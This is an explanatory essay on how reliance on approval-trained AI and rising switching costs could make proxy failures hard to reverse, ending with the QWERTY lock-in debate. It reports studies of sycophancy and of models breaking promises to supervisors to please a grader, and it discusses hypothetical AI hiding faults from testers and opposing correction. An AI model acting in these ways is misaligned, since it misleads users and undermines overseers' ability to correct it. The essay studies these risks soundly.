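# How dependence and switching costs could make the failures of approval-trained AI irreversible

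## AI trained on human approval, and what makes a mistake irreversible

Approval training means adjusting an AI model so that its outputs score well with human raters, with users, or with a model that predicts their ratings. Companies that build chat assistants commonly do some approval training, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They need it because much of what people want from an assistant, such as a clear explanation or sound advice, can't be marked by a computer against an answer key. The rating serves as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a goal that is hard to measure, as exam marks do for learning. A proxy failure is the harm that arises when a system keeps improving on the proxy while the real goal suffers, as when a class's exam marks rise while its understanding of the subject declines.

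A developer who notices a proxy failure can often retrain the model or take it down. That gets harder once offices and hospitals have organized their work around the model and other software depends on it, because removing it would disrupt them. In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a future in which people delegate more and more to systems that pursue proxies, and gradually lose the ability to correct them. Whether this could happen even if no AI resisted correction depends largely on what would be lost by correcting the systems and who would bear those losses.

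### From ratings to behaviour

Training starts with a model that has learned to continue text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company first fine-tunes this model on ideal responses from people or existing models. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and training makes higher-rated responses more likely.

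Human approval enters training through the reward signals. In the classic method, people read two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers then fit a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices by giving each response a score. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, puts the probability that people prefer response A to response B at 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r is a response's score. Equal scores predict an even split, and a one-point lead for A predicts that about 73 people in 100 choose it. The reward model then scores the responses produced in training, because there are too many for people to read. Training also penalizes the AI for straying from the starting model, and developers choose how much weight to give the score relative to that penalty.

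Astronauts cannot see the Great Wall of China from the Moon with the naked eye, but suppose a user assumes they can and asks how wide the wall must be. One kind of answer accepts the premise and gives a width, and another corrects it. Of 100 raters, 60 prefer the answer that accepts the premise, some because they share the mistaken belief and others because they find the correction pedantic. Under the formula, that split gives the accepting answer a score about 0.41 higher. Before approval training, the model accepts the premise in 30% of its answers.

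*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives the standard expression for the effect of training. In the ideal case, training reweights each answer's probability by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the optimisation. If every answer of one kind gets the same score, the odds of accepting the premise grow by a factor of 1.5^β. The model accepts it in 39% of answers at β = 1, 76% at β = 5, and 96% at β = 10. Training has turned a modest majority among the raters into a nearly uniform habit in the model, and the calculation includes no term for intention. If 60 raters had preferred the correction, the same calculation at β = 10 would have cut the mistake to under 1% of answers.

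Researchers call the tendency to affirm a user's mistaken belief sycophancy. To test whether reward models favor it, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions, added pressure from a user who held a wrong answer, and collected 64 responses that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, publicly available reward models gave the endorsing responses a higher average score. The researchers then had a model write several responses and kept only the one with the highest score. Choosing from more responses made the selected one more likely to endorse the error on prompts where the reward favored agreement, and less likely to do so on the others.

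The reward therefore favoured the truth on most prompts, and the human data behind such rewards also look uneven. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), graded how agreeable responses were in three datasets of human preferences. Raters chose the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, but ties in agreeableness were the most common outcome in all three. The margin was often largest where the user was right. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, it reached 23.4 points among voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, but was slightly negative in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. The preference for agreement seems to depend on who the raters are and what the developer asks of them, so a developer could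 reduce it by collecting different data.

### Approval beside checked rewards

In 2026, approval is one of several rewards used to train AI. A program can check whether code passes its tests or whether a sum is correct. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this stage of training, recommends such checks wherever the task allows them, because a model in training can come to exploit flaws in a learned reward model. Programs mostly cannot check open-ended helpfulness, so developers use reward models or rubrics for it. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes rubrics as explicit criteria that an AI judge assesses one by one. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) lists several hybrids that combine preference scores with automatic checks.

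Developers also choose the order in which a model trains on different rewards. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an eight-stage Amazon training recipe, puts the preference reward last so that the model spends less time training on the reward most open to gaming. Human choices remain part of the process at the largest companies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions workers who help improve the company's models through "preference selection".

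Reinforcement learning can teach a model to act on what it believes its grader rewards, which is broader than a leaning towards agreeable answers. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) examined snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's model o3. They trained two copies of each snapshot on invented documents about its grader, the automated process that scores outputs. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other's, these preferences were reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports that a late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time when trained on documents in which the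 grader rewarded completion, and 9% when the grader rewarded honesty. For an early snapshot, the rates were 40% and 24%.

Over the run, then, the model's honesty came to depend more on what its grader supposedly rewarded. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to please its grader, but weaker evidence about approval training in particular, because the grader in the documents was an automatic code grader and the run included no safety training.

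### Dependence, fallbacks and entrenchment

A hypothetical hospital uses an approval-trained model to write the letters patients take home. Patients rate the letters, training favours reassuring ones, and some letters now leave out warnings that patients need. The hospital's dependence on the model is how much its work would suffer if the model stopped. Its switching cost is everything it would lose or spend in replacing the model, including money, time, retraining and service lost to patients in the meantime.

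Switching costs are small in the first month, because the doctors who used to write the letters still work there and remember how. They are the hospital's fallback, a working alternative, human or technical, that can take over when the hospital withdraws the system. Three years later, the hospital has cut the hours it set aside for writing, the pharmacy's software expects the model's format, and the newest doctors have never written such a letter. The model hasn't changed, but withdrawing it is now much harder. Entrenchment is the process by which switching costs grow as people, contracts, software and institutions adapt to a system. Economists have formal models of this process and call its end state lock-in, where a system stays in use because switching costs are too high, whether or not it is the best available.

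Heavy dependence does not always mean high switching costs. A hospital depends on mains electricity around the clock, but with a backup generator it can manage for a day without the mains.

### Three senses of "irreversible"

Correcting a proxy failure means ending it, which does not undo the harm already done. People who call such a failure irreversible may mean only that correcting it is expensive. Suppose the hospital would now have to spend $5 million to replace its model. If someone with the authority to order the replacement expects to gain more than that, the hospital will still replace the model, but late. Expense alone only delays a correction. The failure becomes permanent if nobody who can order the correction finds it worthwhile, or if nobody can carry it out.

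Incentives can leave a mistake uncorrected even when correcting it would save more than it costs. Suppose the faulty letters do $2 million of harm a year, of which $300,000 falls on the hospital as complaints and repeat visits and the rest falls on patients. Replacing the model would cost $5 million and prevent $10 million of harm over five years, but the hospital would save only $1.5 million, so the managers keep the model. They would have switched in the first month, when switching might have cost $200,000.

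In general, the error persists if every party i with the power to order a correction expects a gain B_i smaller than the cost C_i it would bear, regardless of the total gain to everyone. A regulator who represented the patients, a lawsuit, or a cheaper replacement could change the outcome, so the error is permanent only while the incentives stay the same. Entrenchment can also go further, until replacing the model would cost more than the total harm it does. Even a regulator who weighed every interest fairly would then leave it in place.

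Correction is impossible when nobody could achieve it, however much money and effort they spent. Such cases are hard to find, because people can usually relearn a skill or rebuild a system given enough time. A deadline makes impossibility more plausible, for example if the fallback is gone, rebuilding it takes two years, and the people who rely on the service cannot last two months without it. Even then, the operator could keep running the faulty system while building a replacement. This would fail only if the fault also undermined the rebuilding, as it might if the hospital's new doctors could learn to write letters only from the model.

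### Changing the version, the supplier or the class

How hard a mistake is to correct depends on how much has to change. Moving to another version of the same supplier's model leaves contracts, software and most habits in place, and it can be quick. After a sycophantic update in April 2025, OpenAI took around 24 hours to return ChatGPT to an earlier version of GPT-4o. A supplier-level switch replaces one company's model with another company's model trained in a similar way. A class-level switch means no longer relying on any approval-trained AI, and using differently trained systems or no AI instead.

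Switching suppliers can fix problems specific to the old one, such as its prices or outages, but it may not fix a flaw in a training method that suppliers share. Shapira and colleagues found similar rates of error-favouring rewards across reward models with different architectures. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Højmark and colleagues gathered signs of attention to graders in models from several developers. In Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, for example, a monitor of the model's internal activity detected such signs in about 5% of sampled training episodes.

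Developers also build on each other's output. The first stage of Rufus-Air used 17 public datasets, several of which contain responses from other developers' models, including Alibaba's Qwen, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and models from DeepSeek. A habit such as sycophancy could therefore spread from one company's model to another's. Still, the Meta study found wide differences between groups of raters, which suggests that two suppliers could differ a good deal. A buyer who tests for sycophancy before signing may be able to pick the better supplier.

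For some work, there is no obvious alternative to switch to from approval-trained AI as a class. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model whose reinforcement learning uses only rewards that a program can check, which is possible because every prompt in its training corpus has an unambiguous check. Other work has no such check. For example, no program can check whether a letter will get a frightened patient to take the right pills.

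Models trained without human raters are still trained on a proxy. The o3 snapshots did what an automatic grader would supposedly reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with AI judges, and it agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often when the judges' rubrics stressed values such as supportiveness and empathy than when they played those values down. The effect is modest, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. For the hospital, switching away from this whole class of models probably means doctors writing letters again, and how difficult that is depends on how many of them can still write them.

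### Entrenchment without resistance

The hospital's model does nothing to keep itself in use, and a fixed set of letter templates could become just as hard to remove. Strategic resistance is a different danger, in which an AI system acts to prevent its correction or removal because correction would keep it from achieving its aims. For example, a system might hide a fault from its testers so that they do not retrain it.

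Højmark and colleagues note that a model may pursue its grader's approval as an end in itself or to protect some other objective, for instance by avoiding modification. Only the second kind of model is resisting correction. The two can be difficult to tell apart from outside, and the researchers' measurement does not separate them, because both kinds of model do what the grader rewards.

Reliance and resistance can also occur together. One threat model in Anthropic's system card concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate capacity to act towards goals and conceal doing so. Entrenchment requires only the reliance, so switching costs could keep rising even if a search for hidden goals found none. The two problems therefore need different precautions. A hospital that keeps a few doctors in practice at writing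 letters makes it easier to stop using its model, but if the model concealed its faults, those doctors would help only after someone had found the faults.

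## The argument that dependence could make proxy failures permanent

The argument usually starts from Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), whose first part describes a failure so gradual that people may never agree on when it began. Machine learning favours goals that are easy to measure, such as lowering reported crime, over goals that are not, such as preventing crime, because a computer can try a huge number of strategies and keep whatever raises the score. Two of Christiano's examples resemble approval training: persuading people instead of helping them find out what is true, and improving their reported life satisfaction instead of their lives.

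For a while the proxies work, and people grow richer. When improving a proxy no longer serves the goal behind it, people notice and patch the system. Suppose a police force uses AI to reduce complaints, and the AI starts to discourage people from complaining. The city can choose a better measure or ban the tactic. But the systems grow more complex, until nobody can work out the next patch by reasoning. People then leave the patching to trial and error as well, which needs its own measurable target and so has the same problem. Eventually, large-scale reforms meet opposition from "millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals", and a country that slows down falls behind its rivals economically and militarily.

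Sam Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, pointed out a gap in this story. The AI systems in it do not directly cause human extinction, so the story describes an existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term potential, only if the world gets stuck in that state. Clarke proposed five mechanisms that could make it stick:

- **Short-term incentives:** each company or government does better for now by using the systems.
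- **Regulatory capture:** people who profit from the systems lobby against restrictions.
- **Genuine ambiguity:** reasonable people disagree about whether things are going badly.
- **Dependency and deskilling:** society can no longer function without the systems, and people lose the skills to replace them.
- **Opposition:** the AI systems themselves work against attempts to take back control.

Clarke's summary says that incentives, capture and ambiguity explain why a correction comes late, while dependency and opposition explain why it might never come. Without opposition by AI, the argument has six premises:

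1. Institutions come to rely on AI systems that optimize proxies, such as human approval.
2. In time, the systems do serious harm to the goals that the proxies stood for.
3. People cannot repair the systems well enough to end the harm.
4. Incentives, lobbying and disagreement delay the withdrawal of the systems, even after many people recognize the harm.
5. During the delay, society adapts to the systems, until withdrawing them costs more than anyone with the power to do so will pay.
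6. This never changes.

If all six hold, the failure is permanent even though no AI acted to prevent its correction. The first five could hold and the failure could still end after fifty years, so the case for permanence depends on the sixth.

### Serious harm and failed repairs

Premise 1 is partly a forecast. Clarke assumes a world where AI runs a very large share of the economy and developers still can't train it to pursue goals that are hard to measure. A single hospital or ministry could become dependent much sooner, but its mistake would be local.

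Assessing Premise 2 requires comparing a system that pursues a flawed proxy with whatever it replaced, because the system may still do better. Clarke's example of a harmful proxy was predictive policing in the United States, where police departments kept using cheap algorithms that were biased against people of colour. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, questioned the example in the comments. He was not sure that people would, on reflection, choose more crime at higher cost with only human bias over less crime at lower cost with a biased algorithm.

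Clarke accepted the point and added that using an algorithm now may entrench it or set a precedent for others. A city could therefore be right to adopt a flawed system today and still make a later, more important correction harder.

The harm from proxies varies greatly across human institutions. Clarke describes CompStat, a system that US police departments use to track crime and police activity, and that affects officers' pay and promotion. In one year, New York's reported crime rate was down 80%, but officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40%. Clarke thinks CompStat may have left cities less safe than they would have been without it. By contrast, the pressure on academics to publish distorts research, but much important work continues, and no clearly better system is available. Premise 2 requires proxy failures to be worse than the available alternatives, which is not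 always the case.

People's ability to repair the systems depends partly on seeing what has gone wrong. Clarke argued that investigators caught the manipulation of CompStat because human institutions are at least somewhat open to inspection, whereas machine-learning systems are hard to interpret. Shah replied that these systems are much more interpretable than human beings, so replacing individual workers with them should not make matters worse. A single AI that replaced a whole institution probably would be harder to interpret, but Shah expected that stage to come after the last chance to prevent the failure. Another commenter, Ofer, objected that a newspaper editor can explain why a story is on the front page, while Facebook's algorithm's reasons for showing someone a particular post are harder to identify.

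Even if Ofer is right, people who have a fallback can stop using a system they don't understand. A failed repair can therefore make a failure permanent only when stopping has also become too difficult.

### Reasons for delay

The incentive problem in premise 4 can arise even when everyone with power would gain from a correction. Suppose ten news companies use a model that writes agreeable but unreliable stories. Each company saves $2 million a year by using it, but each company's use also does $5 million of damage a year to public trust in news, and the ten share that loss equally.

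A company that stops alone gives up $2 million and recovers only $500,000. If all ten stop, each gives up $2 million and recovers $5 million, a gain of $3 million. Every company wants the others to stop but has no reason to go first, which Clarke calls a collective action problem. A rule binding all ten would solve it, which is why lobbying against such rules matters.

Clarke's example of regulatory capture is Facebook, which spent $17 million lobbying the US government in 2019 while regulators were trying to introduce new rules. In Christiano's scenario, AI would do some of this lobbying. A company's profit-seeking system might oppose regulations that would reduce profits, much as the company's human lobbyists do now. The system would be doing what its owners wanted, so the opposition could be fierce even if no AI were trying to protect itself.

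The evidence is most ambiguous when it consists of the same numbers that the systems optimize. If AI raises reported safety and satisfaction, people who think all is well can cite the statistics, while critics may have only a vague sense that life could be better. Clarke's example is an AI police service that tries to minimize complaints by the end of each day. It might offer better protection to people who don't complain, which would destroy the evidence a reformer needs even if the service had no plan to stay in power.

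Mutual trust between people and AI could make the confusion worse. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) models a group of N agents who update their beliefs about some quantity, where λ₁ and λ₂ are the degrees of trust between humans and AI. The critical point is (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ = 1, which a group of 101 reaches when trust is 0.1 in each direction. In simulations, the group's beliefs moved towards the truth when (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ was 0.9, but settled on a false value in all 15 runs when it was 1.1.

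The model supports the idea that a group can become sure of something false through deference alone. Because it concerns beliefs, it can help explain why people fail to agree that a system is harmful, but not why they would keep one they all knew was harmful.

Clarke uses climate change as a precedent for the roles of incentives, lobbying and ambiguity. Electricity companies profited from fossil fuels, oil companies lobbied against climate laws, and scientists did not reach a consensus on human-caused emissions until the 1990s. But the irreversible part of climate change comes from physical changes to the climate. An institution's reliance on an AI model involves no such physical change, so the argument needs another explanation for permanence.

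### Whether dependence is enough

Clarke uses electricity to illustrate dependency. If new research showed that using electricity would eventually make humanity's future worse than it could have been, Clarke expects that people would look for ways to modify the electricity network and try to refute the research, but would be unlikely to give electricity up. Giving it up might cause society to collapse. Even if it did not, the disruption would make conflict more likely and leave people less able to deal with other dangers.

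This is persuasive about electricity as a whole, but people can depend on a service without depending on any one way of supplying it. Coal once generated most of Britain's electricity, yet Britain closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024 without losing its electricity supply. Similarly, a hospital that can't manage without AI could still switch to a better model. The analogy supports permanence only if every model that could do the job shares the flaw, as might happen if approval training itself causes it. The hospital couldn't then escape the flaw by switching models.

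The harm in Clarke's example is also distant and uncertain, which makes it easy to ignore. If electricity were visibly killing thousands of people a week, governments would ration it and pay for alternatives. A defender of the argument can reply that proxy failures may well be hard to notice too, since the statistics keep improving. But the harder the harm is to notice, the harder it is to show that it is serious enough to satisfy premise 2.

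Unlike electricity, AI often has a human fallback at first, because the people who used to do the work still can. Clarke expects this to change as AI replaces doctors and lawyers, because society would save money by closing most medical and law schools. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, add that human skills can start to decline before AI is ready to replace them. People who expect a machine to take over a profession have less reason to train for it, and employers have less reason to train them. The resulting shortage of skilled workers increases the need for automation. This is a prediction based on incentives, and studies that measure people's skills are a better guide to how far the decline has gone.

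A more recent version of the argument centres on dependence. In *Position: AI Lock-In Is in Progress, and We Must Be Prepared*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Kim, Lee and colleagues use "AI lock-in" to mean reliance that erodes people's skills and leaves them exposed when AI fails or becomes unavailable. They describe it at the level of individuals, societies and nations, and warn that service disruptions or geopolitical conflicts could make the danger much greater.

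Kim and colleagues worry mainly about losing AI suddenly, whereas Clarke worries about being unable to give it up. Both dangers come from the lack of a fallback, but an outage can also warn people about their dependence. A hospital whose model fails for two days finds out which of its doctors can still write letters without it, and may train more of them to do so.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, explain how dependence can weaken control while leaving formal authority intact. An organization may have the legal right to switch a system off and physical access to the machines, yet keep the system running because it has no workable alternative. Their analysis lists six things that affect the ability to intervene:

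- whether people can locate the harmful process
- whether they can observe what it does
- whether someone has effective authority to act
- whether they can isolate the relevant parts
- how much important work depends on the system
- whether an independent fallback exists

An off switch covers only part of this list. The fallback also must not share the fault that prompted the shutdown. A second copy of the same model would protect the hospital against a broken server, but not against a fault that both copies learned in training.

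Sienicki and Sienicki do not think this loss of control is inevitable, because retained expertise, independent fallbacks and tested transition plans all make the systems easier to interrupt. This answers premise 5 where an institution makes such preparations in time. But every year without a failure makes the preparations look like waste, and a competitor that skips them has lower costs. Dependence may therefore grow fastest where the systems seem to be working well.

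Clarke is less definite about dependency than the summary of the five mechanisms suggests. After describing the first four, Clarke asks whether people would eventually make a proper attempt to fix the problem, even if it meant costly retraining and disruption. Clarke doubts this because of opposition by AI. On this reading, dependency makes a correction harder, but it is the opposition that prevents one.

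Shah's summary for the *Alignment Newsletter* groups the mechanisms differently. Shah expected lock-in mainly from dependency and opposition and thought the other three mechanisms less important, but did not say whether dependency alone would be enough.

Clarke's three historical precedents give the argument little support, because only the shift to farming became permanent through dependence. The one Shah liked best was the British colonization of New Zealand. Māori tribes traded land for guns and metal tools, and each had reason to, because tribes with guns devastated rivals without them. Trade at first made the Māori better off, and around 540 chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi. Once the British had established themselves, they broke agreements, confiscated land and fought wars. The Māori lost control for good largely because other people fought to take and keep it, so the case is better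 evidence that opponents can make a loss of control permanent than that dependence can.

### One-off and yearly costs

Whether a failure becomes permanent also depends on the kind of switching cost. Suppose a failure does $2 million of harm a year and switching to a sound system would cost $30 million once. Ignoring interest, the switch pays for itself after fifteen years. A manager who plans five years ahead compares the $30 million cost with $10 million of avoided harm and keeps the flawed system. If the next manager also plans five years ahead, they make the same choice.

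A chain of short-sighted decisions could keep the failure going for a century, even though each manager only postponed the correction. Clarke's division between mechanisms of delay and mechanisms of permanence is less sharp than it looks, because unchanging incentives can delay a correction forever. But one far-sighted manager, or a law requiring the switch, would end the failure.

The position is worse if the alternative has higher running costs. Suppose the institution would have to spend an extra $3 million a year without the system to prevent the same $2 million of harm. Taking a longer view no longer helps, because each year adds $3 million in costs and only $2 million in benefits. This is the strongest case that dependence alone could make the failures permanent. It resembles the electricity example, in which people would still miss electricity long after paying for the changeover.

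It still falls short of premise 6. The extra $3 million depends on the alternatives available now, and a cheaper method of training or a better way of organizing the work could reduce it. The failure would be permanent only if it outlasted every such improvement. That could happen if the dependence also stopped people from looking for improvements, or if those who wanted them lost the power to make them.

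### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose that power. They argue that economies and states serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human work. In the United States, about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70% of GDP. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives even a dictator some reason to keep people healthy, educated and willing to cooperate.

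If AI does the work, governments have less reason to listen to their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to rentier states, which draw their income from sources such as oil and so depend less on their citizens' taxes. A government that got its income from the profits of AI companies would lose less by ignoring its people. If AI also ran its police and army, a strike, a mutiny or an uprising would threaten it less.

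The effects could spread between institutions. Companies could use their profits to influence laws and public opinion, and the new laws could increase their profits. Attempts to help might shift the problem elsewhere. For example, if the state supported everyone who lost work to AI, people would keep an income but would depend on the state for it. People and institutions following ordinary incentives could bring all this about without any AI plotting it.

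This gives premise 6 a mechanism that high switching costs alone do not provide. Growing harm increases the pressure to correct a failure as long as the people who suffer from it have power. If they lose that power, the harm can grow without giving the people in charge any more reason to act. In the earlier condition for a lasting error, the total gain from correcting the error rises, but B_i, the gain to each party able to order the correction, stays small.

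The mechanism is not specific to approval training. Kulveit and colleagues say that the drift could occur even if every AI did what its users specified, so solving sycophancy would not remove the risk. Evidence of sycophancy therefore does not show that people are losing power.

Norway is a possible counterexample to the comparison with oil states. It was a democracy before it found oil in the North Sea and remained one afterwards. Institutions that are strong when the new income arrives may be able to keep control of it. But Kulveit and colleagues could reasonably reply that Norway still needs its citizens as workers, officials and soldiers. No country has yet been able to do without nearly all of its people's work, so past cases can't show how a government would behave if it could. The proposed mechanism is coherent, but there is little direct evidence for its final stage.

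### Resistance from people

The main sociological objection is that the argument leaves out resistance. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes the danger worse. Societies also produce feedback that slows a technology down. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America contested the use of AI and demanded protective rules. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organize than earlier workers were.

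Jedlička argues that expectations alone could set off such a reaction. If enough people believe that a decisive advance in AI is near, their response could change how AI develops before the advance arrives. Jedlička calls such a break a "social singularity". It could lead to tighter control, but also to conflict or a stronger version of the existing order.

These examples show that people resist, but they are weaker evidence that resistance works. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct impact of the machine-breaking was often short-lived. Protesters against AI might also find it harder to disrupt an economy that no longer needed their labour, and Kulveit and colleagues expect automated surveillance and policing to make protest less effective. Resistance is most likely to succeed while the economy still needs workers' labour, but the harm may become obvious only after workers have lost much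 of that leverage.

Dependence can also give people a reason to defend AI. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", made up of entrepreneurs, employees and service companies whose livelihoods depend on the growth of AI. They would have the money and the motive to resist withdrawal, so withdrawal could still meet opposition even though this version of the argument leaves out opposition from the AI itself. People harmed by AI might form a rival bloc. Nobody can say in advance which bloc would win, and the proxy failures would be permanent only if the loyalists kept winning.

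Differences between countries make that harder. The European Union, China and the United States have different laws and institutions, and Jedlička expects them to adopt AI at different speeds and in different ways. A country that kept training doctors could later help one that had stopped. A failure would be permanent worldwide only if no country could still provide this kind of help.

Christiano replies that countries that slow down lose ground to those that don't. Kulveit and colleagues similarly warn that the most powerful economies might be those whose people had the least influence. But a country that falls behind can still survive and preserve knowledge that a richer one has lost, unless the richer one conquers it or pressures it into adopting the same systems. Competition is therefore a better reason to expect dependence to spread widely than to expect it to leave no exceptions.

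### Evidence that a failure will last

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a society's failure to recover by any given date does not prove that it cannot recover. A claim of irreversibility therefore needs evidence about what removes the realistic ways to recover. They apply the same standard to delegation: handing important decisions to AI does not amount to permanent disempowerment while people can still replace the systems and revise the arrangement. Premise 6 remains unproved by this standard.

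*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) rates the reversibility of fifteen developments that could stop governments from restraining advanced AI, which allows a rough comparison between dependence and other dangers. It rates "societal dependence and public support" as difficult to reverse, and both continued algorithmic progress and the release of catastrophically dangerous models as "almost impossible" to reverse. A model release is harder to reverse than dependence because anyone can copy the model and nobody can confirm that every copy is gone, whereas people can in principle rebuild a fallback and retrain a workforce.

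These ratings are one researcher's judgements about the power to restrain AI development rather than the power to correct a proxy failure. Still, they suggest that someone very worried about irreversible changes in AI can regard dependence as one of the less permanent ones. Barnett also lists dependence and AI companies' influence as factors that worsen each other's effects, so dependence could become harder to undo if those companies gained political power.

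The best reply to the demand for proof is that proof may come too late. Barnett argues that people may be unable to tell when they are about to pass a point of no return, and recommends keeping options open while that is still fairly easy. Kim and colleagues likewise want society to prepare before its dependence becomes irreversible. This is a sound reason to maintain fallbacks even if permanent failure is unlikely, because they also help with outages and failures that are difficult but possible to correct.

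An institution can learn something about how dependent it is on a model without waiting for a crisis. A hospital could withdraw its letter-writing model for a week each year and record which letters went out late, how many mistakes the doctors made and how much the week cost. If the cost rose every year, the hospital would be growing more entrenched. Managers could see from the increase how much waiting was adding to the cost of going back, though it would not prove that the hospital could never go back.

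## The QWERTY keyboard and the economics of lock-in

Since the 1980s, economists have studied how going back on a choice can grow more expensive. They call this path dependence, meaning that early and sometimes accidental choices shape which later choices are possible or affordable. Their best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard, which the economic historian Paul David used to argue that a free market can settle on an inferior technology and stay with it. If David is right, people could also stay with a flawed AI system even if nobody forced them to and the system did nothing to keep them.

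### How QWERTY became the standard

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traced the QWERTY layout to a mechanical problem. In the 1860s Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, built a typewriter whose typebars jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession. The bars hit the paper out of sight, so a typist might discover only later that a stuck bar had printed the same letter repeatedly. Sholes rearranged the keys by trial and error to reduce the jams and arrived at a layout close to QWERTY. Mechanics at Remington, the arms maker that took over production in 1873, made the final changes. They put every letter of "TYPE WRITER" in one row, which let salesmen impress customers by typing the name quickly.

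QWERTY's early lead was small. A QWERTY typewriter cost $125 during an economic slump, and there were probably not many more than 5,000 in the United States at the start of the 1880s. Rival makers soon sold typewriters that had no typebars to jam. Two of these, the Hammond and the Blickensderfer, came with the "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of typewriters without typebars began to offer QWERTY as well.

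David's explanation begins with touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and used Remington's QWERTY layout from the start. An employer's typewriters and a typist's skill were now worth more if their layouts matched, which David calls technical interrelatedness. This produced economies of scale, because each new QWERTY typist gave employers more reason to buy QWERTY machines, and each new machine gave learners more reason to choose QWERTY.

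Retraining was also expensive, which made the investment in typing skills hard to reverse. Manufacturers could change the keys on their machines cheaply, so they adapted to the typists, who would otherwise have had to unlearn years of habit. Employers had little reason to pay for retraining, since a retrained typist could take the new skill to another firm.

David concluded that competition had driven the industry to standardize too early on "the wrong system". As evidence, he cited the Dvorak keyboard, which August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in the 1930s. According to David, US Navy experiments in the 1940s had shown that typists who switched to it worked so much faster that their added output covered the cost of retraining within ten days.

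According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Fact of Fiction The Legend of the QWERTY Keyboard*, several of the largest typewriter makers, including Remington, merged in 1893 and adopted QWERTY as their common layout. If the merger was decisive, thousands of separate choices mattered less than David suggested. But the two explanations could both be true, because a large base of trained typists would have made QWERTY the obvious choice for the merged company.

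### Whether QWERTY is inferior

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed David's conclusion in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) and again in *Typing Errors* (1996), an article in Reason magazine. They had trouble finding the Navy study, and got a copy from an organization called Dvorak International only after searching the Library of Congress, the National Archives and other collections.

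In the study, 14 typists retrained on Dvorak keyboards for 83 hours, and their average speed rose from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75%. Another 18 typists took extra training on QWERTY and improved by 28%, from 29 words a minute. But the study measured the two gains differently. It compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, but used the averages of the QWERTY group's first four and last four tests, so some of the QWERTY group's early improvement counted towards its starting speed. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that this adjustment to the starting speed alone cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half.

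Undoing that adjustment would bring the QWERTY gain to roughly 50%, still below 75%. But the remaining gap means little because the report does not explain how the Navy chose either group. Dvorak, who owned the patent, was also the Navy's top expert on time-and-motion studies. Earle Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, reported that Dvorak had conducted the experiment himself.

Strong ran a more careful test for the US General Services Administration in 1956. Ten government typists retrained on Dvorak keyboards for four hours a day and took well over 25 days to regain their old speeds. They then continued training alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, and the QWERTY group improved faster. Strong concluded that retraining would never pay for itself.

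This is good evidence that an employer should not have retrained its typists, but weaker evidence about which layout is better for a beginner, because everyone in the test had learned QWERTY first. West (1998), in *The Standard and Dvorak Keyboards Revisited*, had eight experienced QWERTY typists type common letter pairs on both keyboards and found Dvorak 4.0% faster. The sample was small and people don't type isolated letter pairs at work, but the result suggests Dvorak may have a slight advantage.

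A slightly faster keyboard may not be worth learning. Suppose Dvorak is 4% faster in ordinary typing and retraining takes 100 hours. A typist would need about 2,500 hours of typing, more than a year of full-time work, to make up the lost time. Someone who types for an hour each working day would need about ten years. So QWERTY could be the worse keyboard even though most people who already use it are right to keep it.

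David's defenders can point out that he never based the whole theory on keyboards. In 1985 he called the story illustrative and said it did not establish how much of the world works this way. His definition of path dependence requires only that events far in the past, including chance ones, importantly influence the outcome, and that outcome can still be good. In a later reply, *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, he argued that the policy implications of path dependence are subtler than his critics assumed, and usually quite different.

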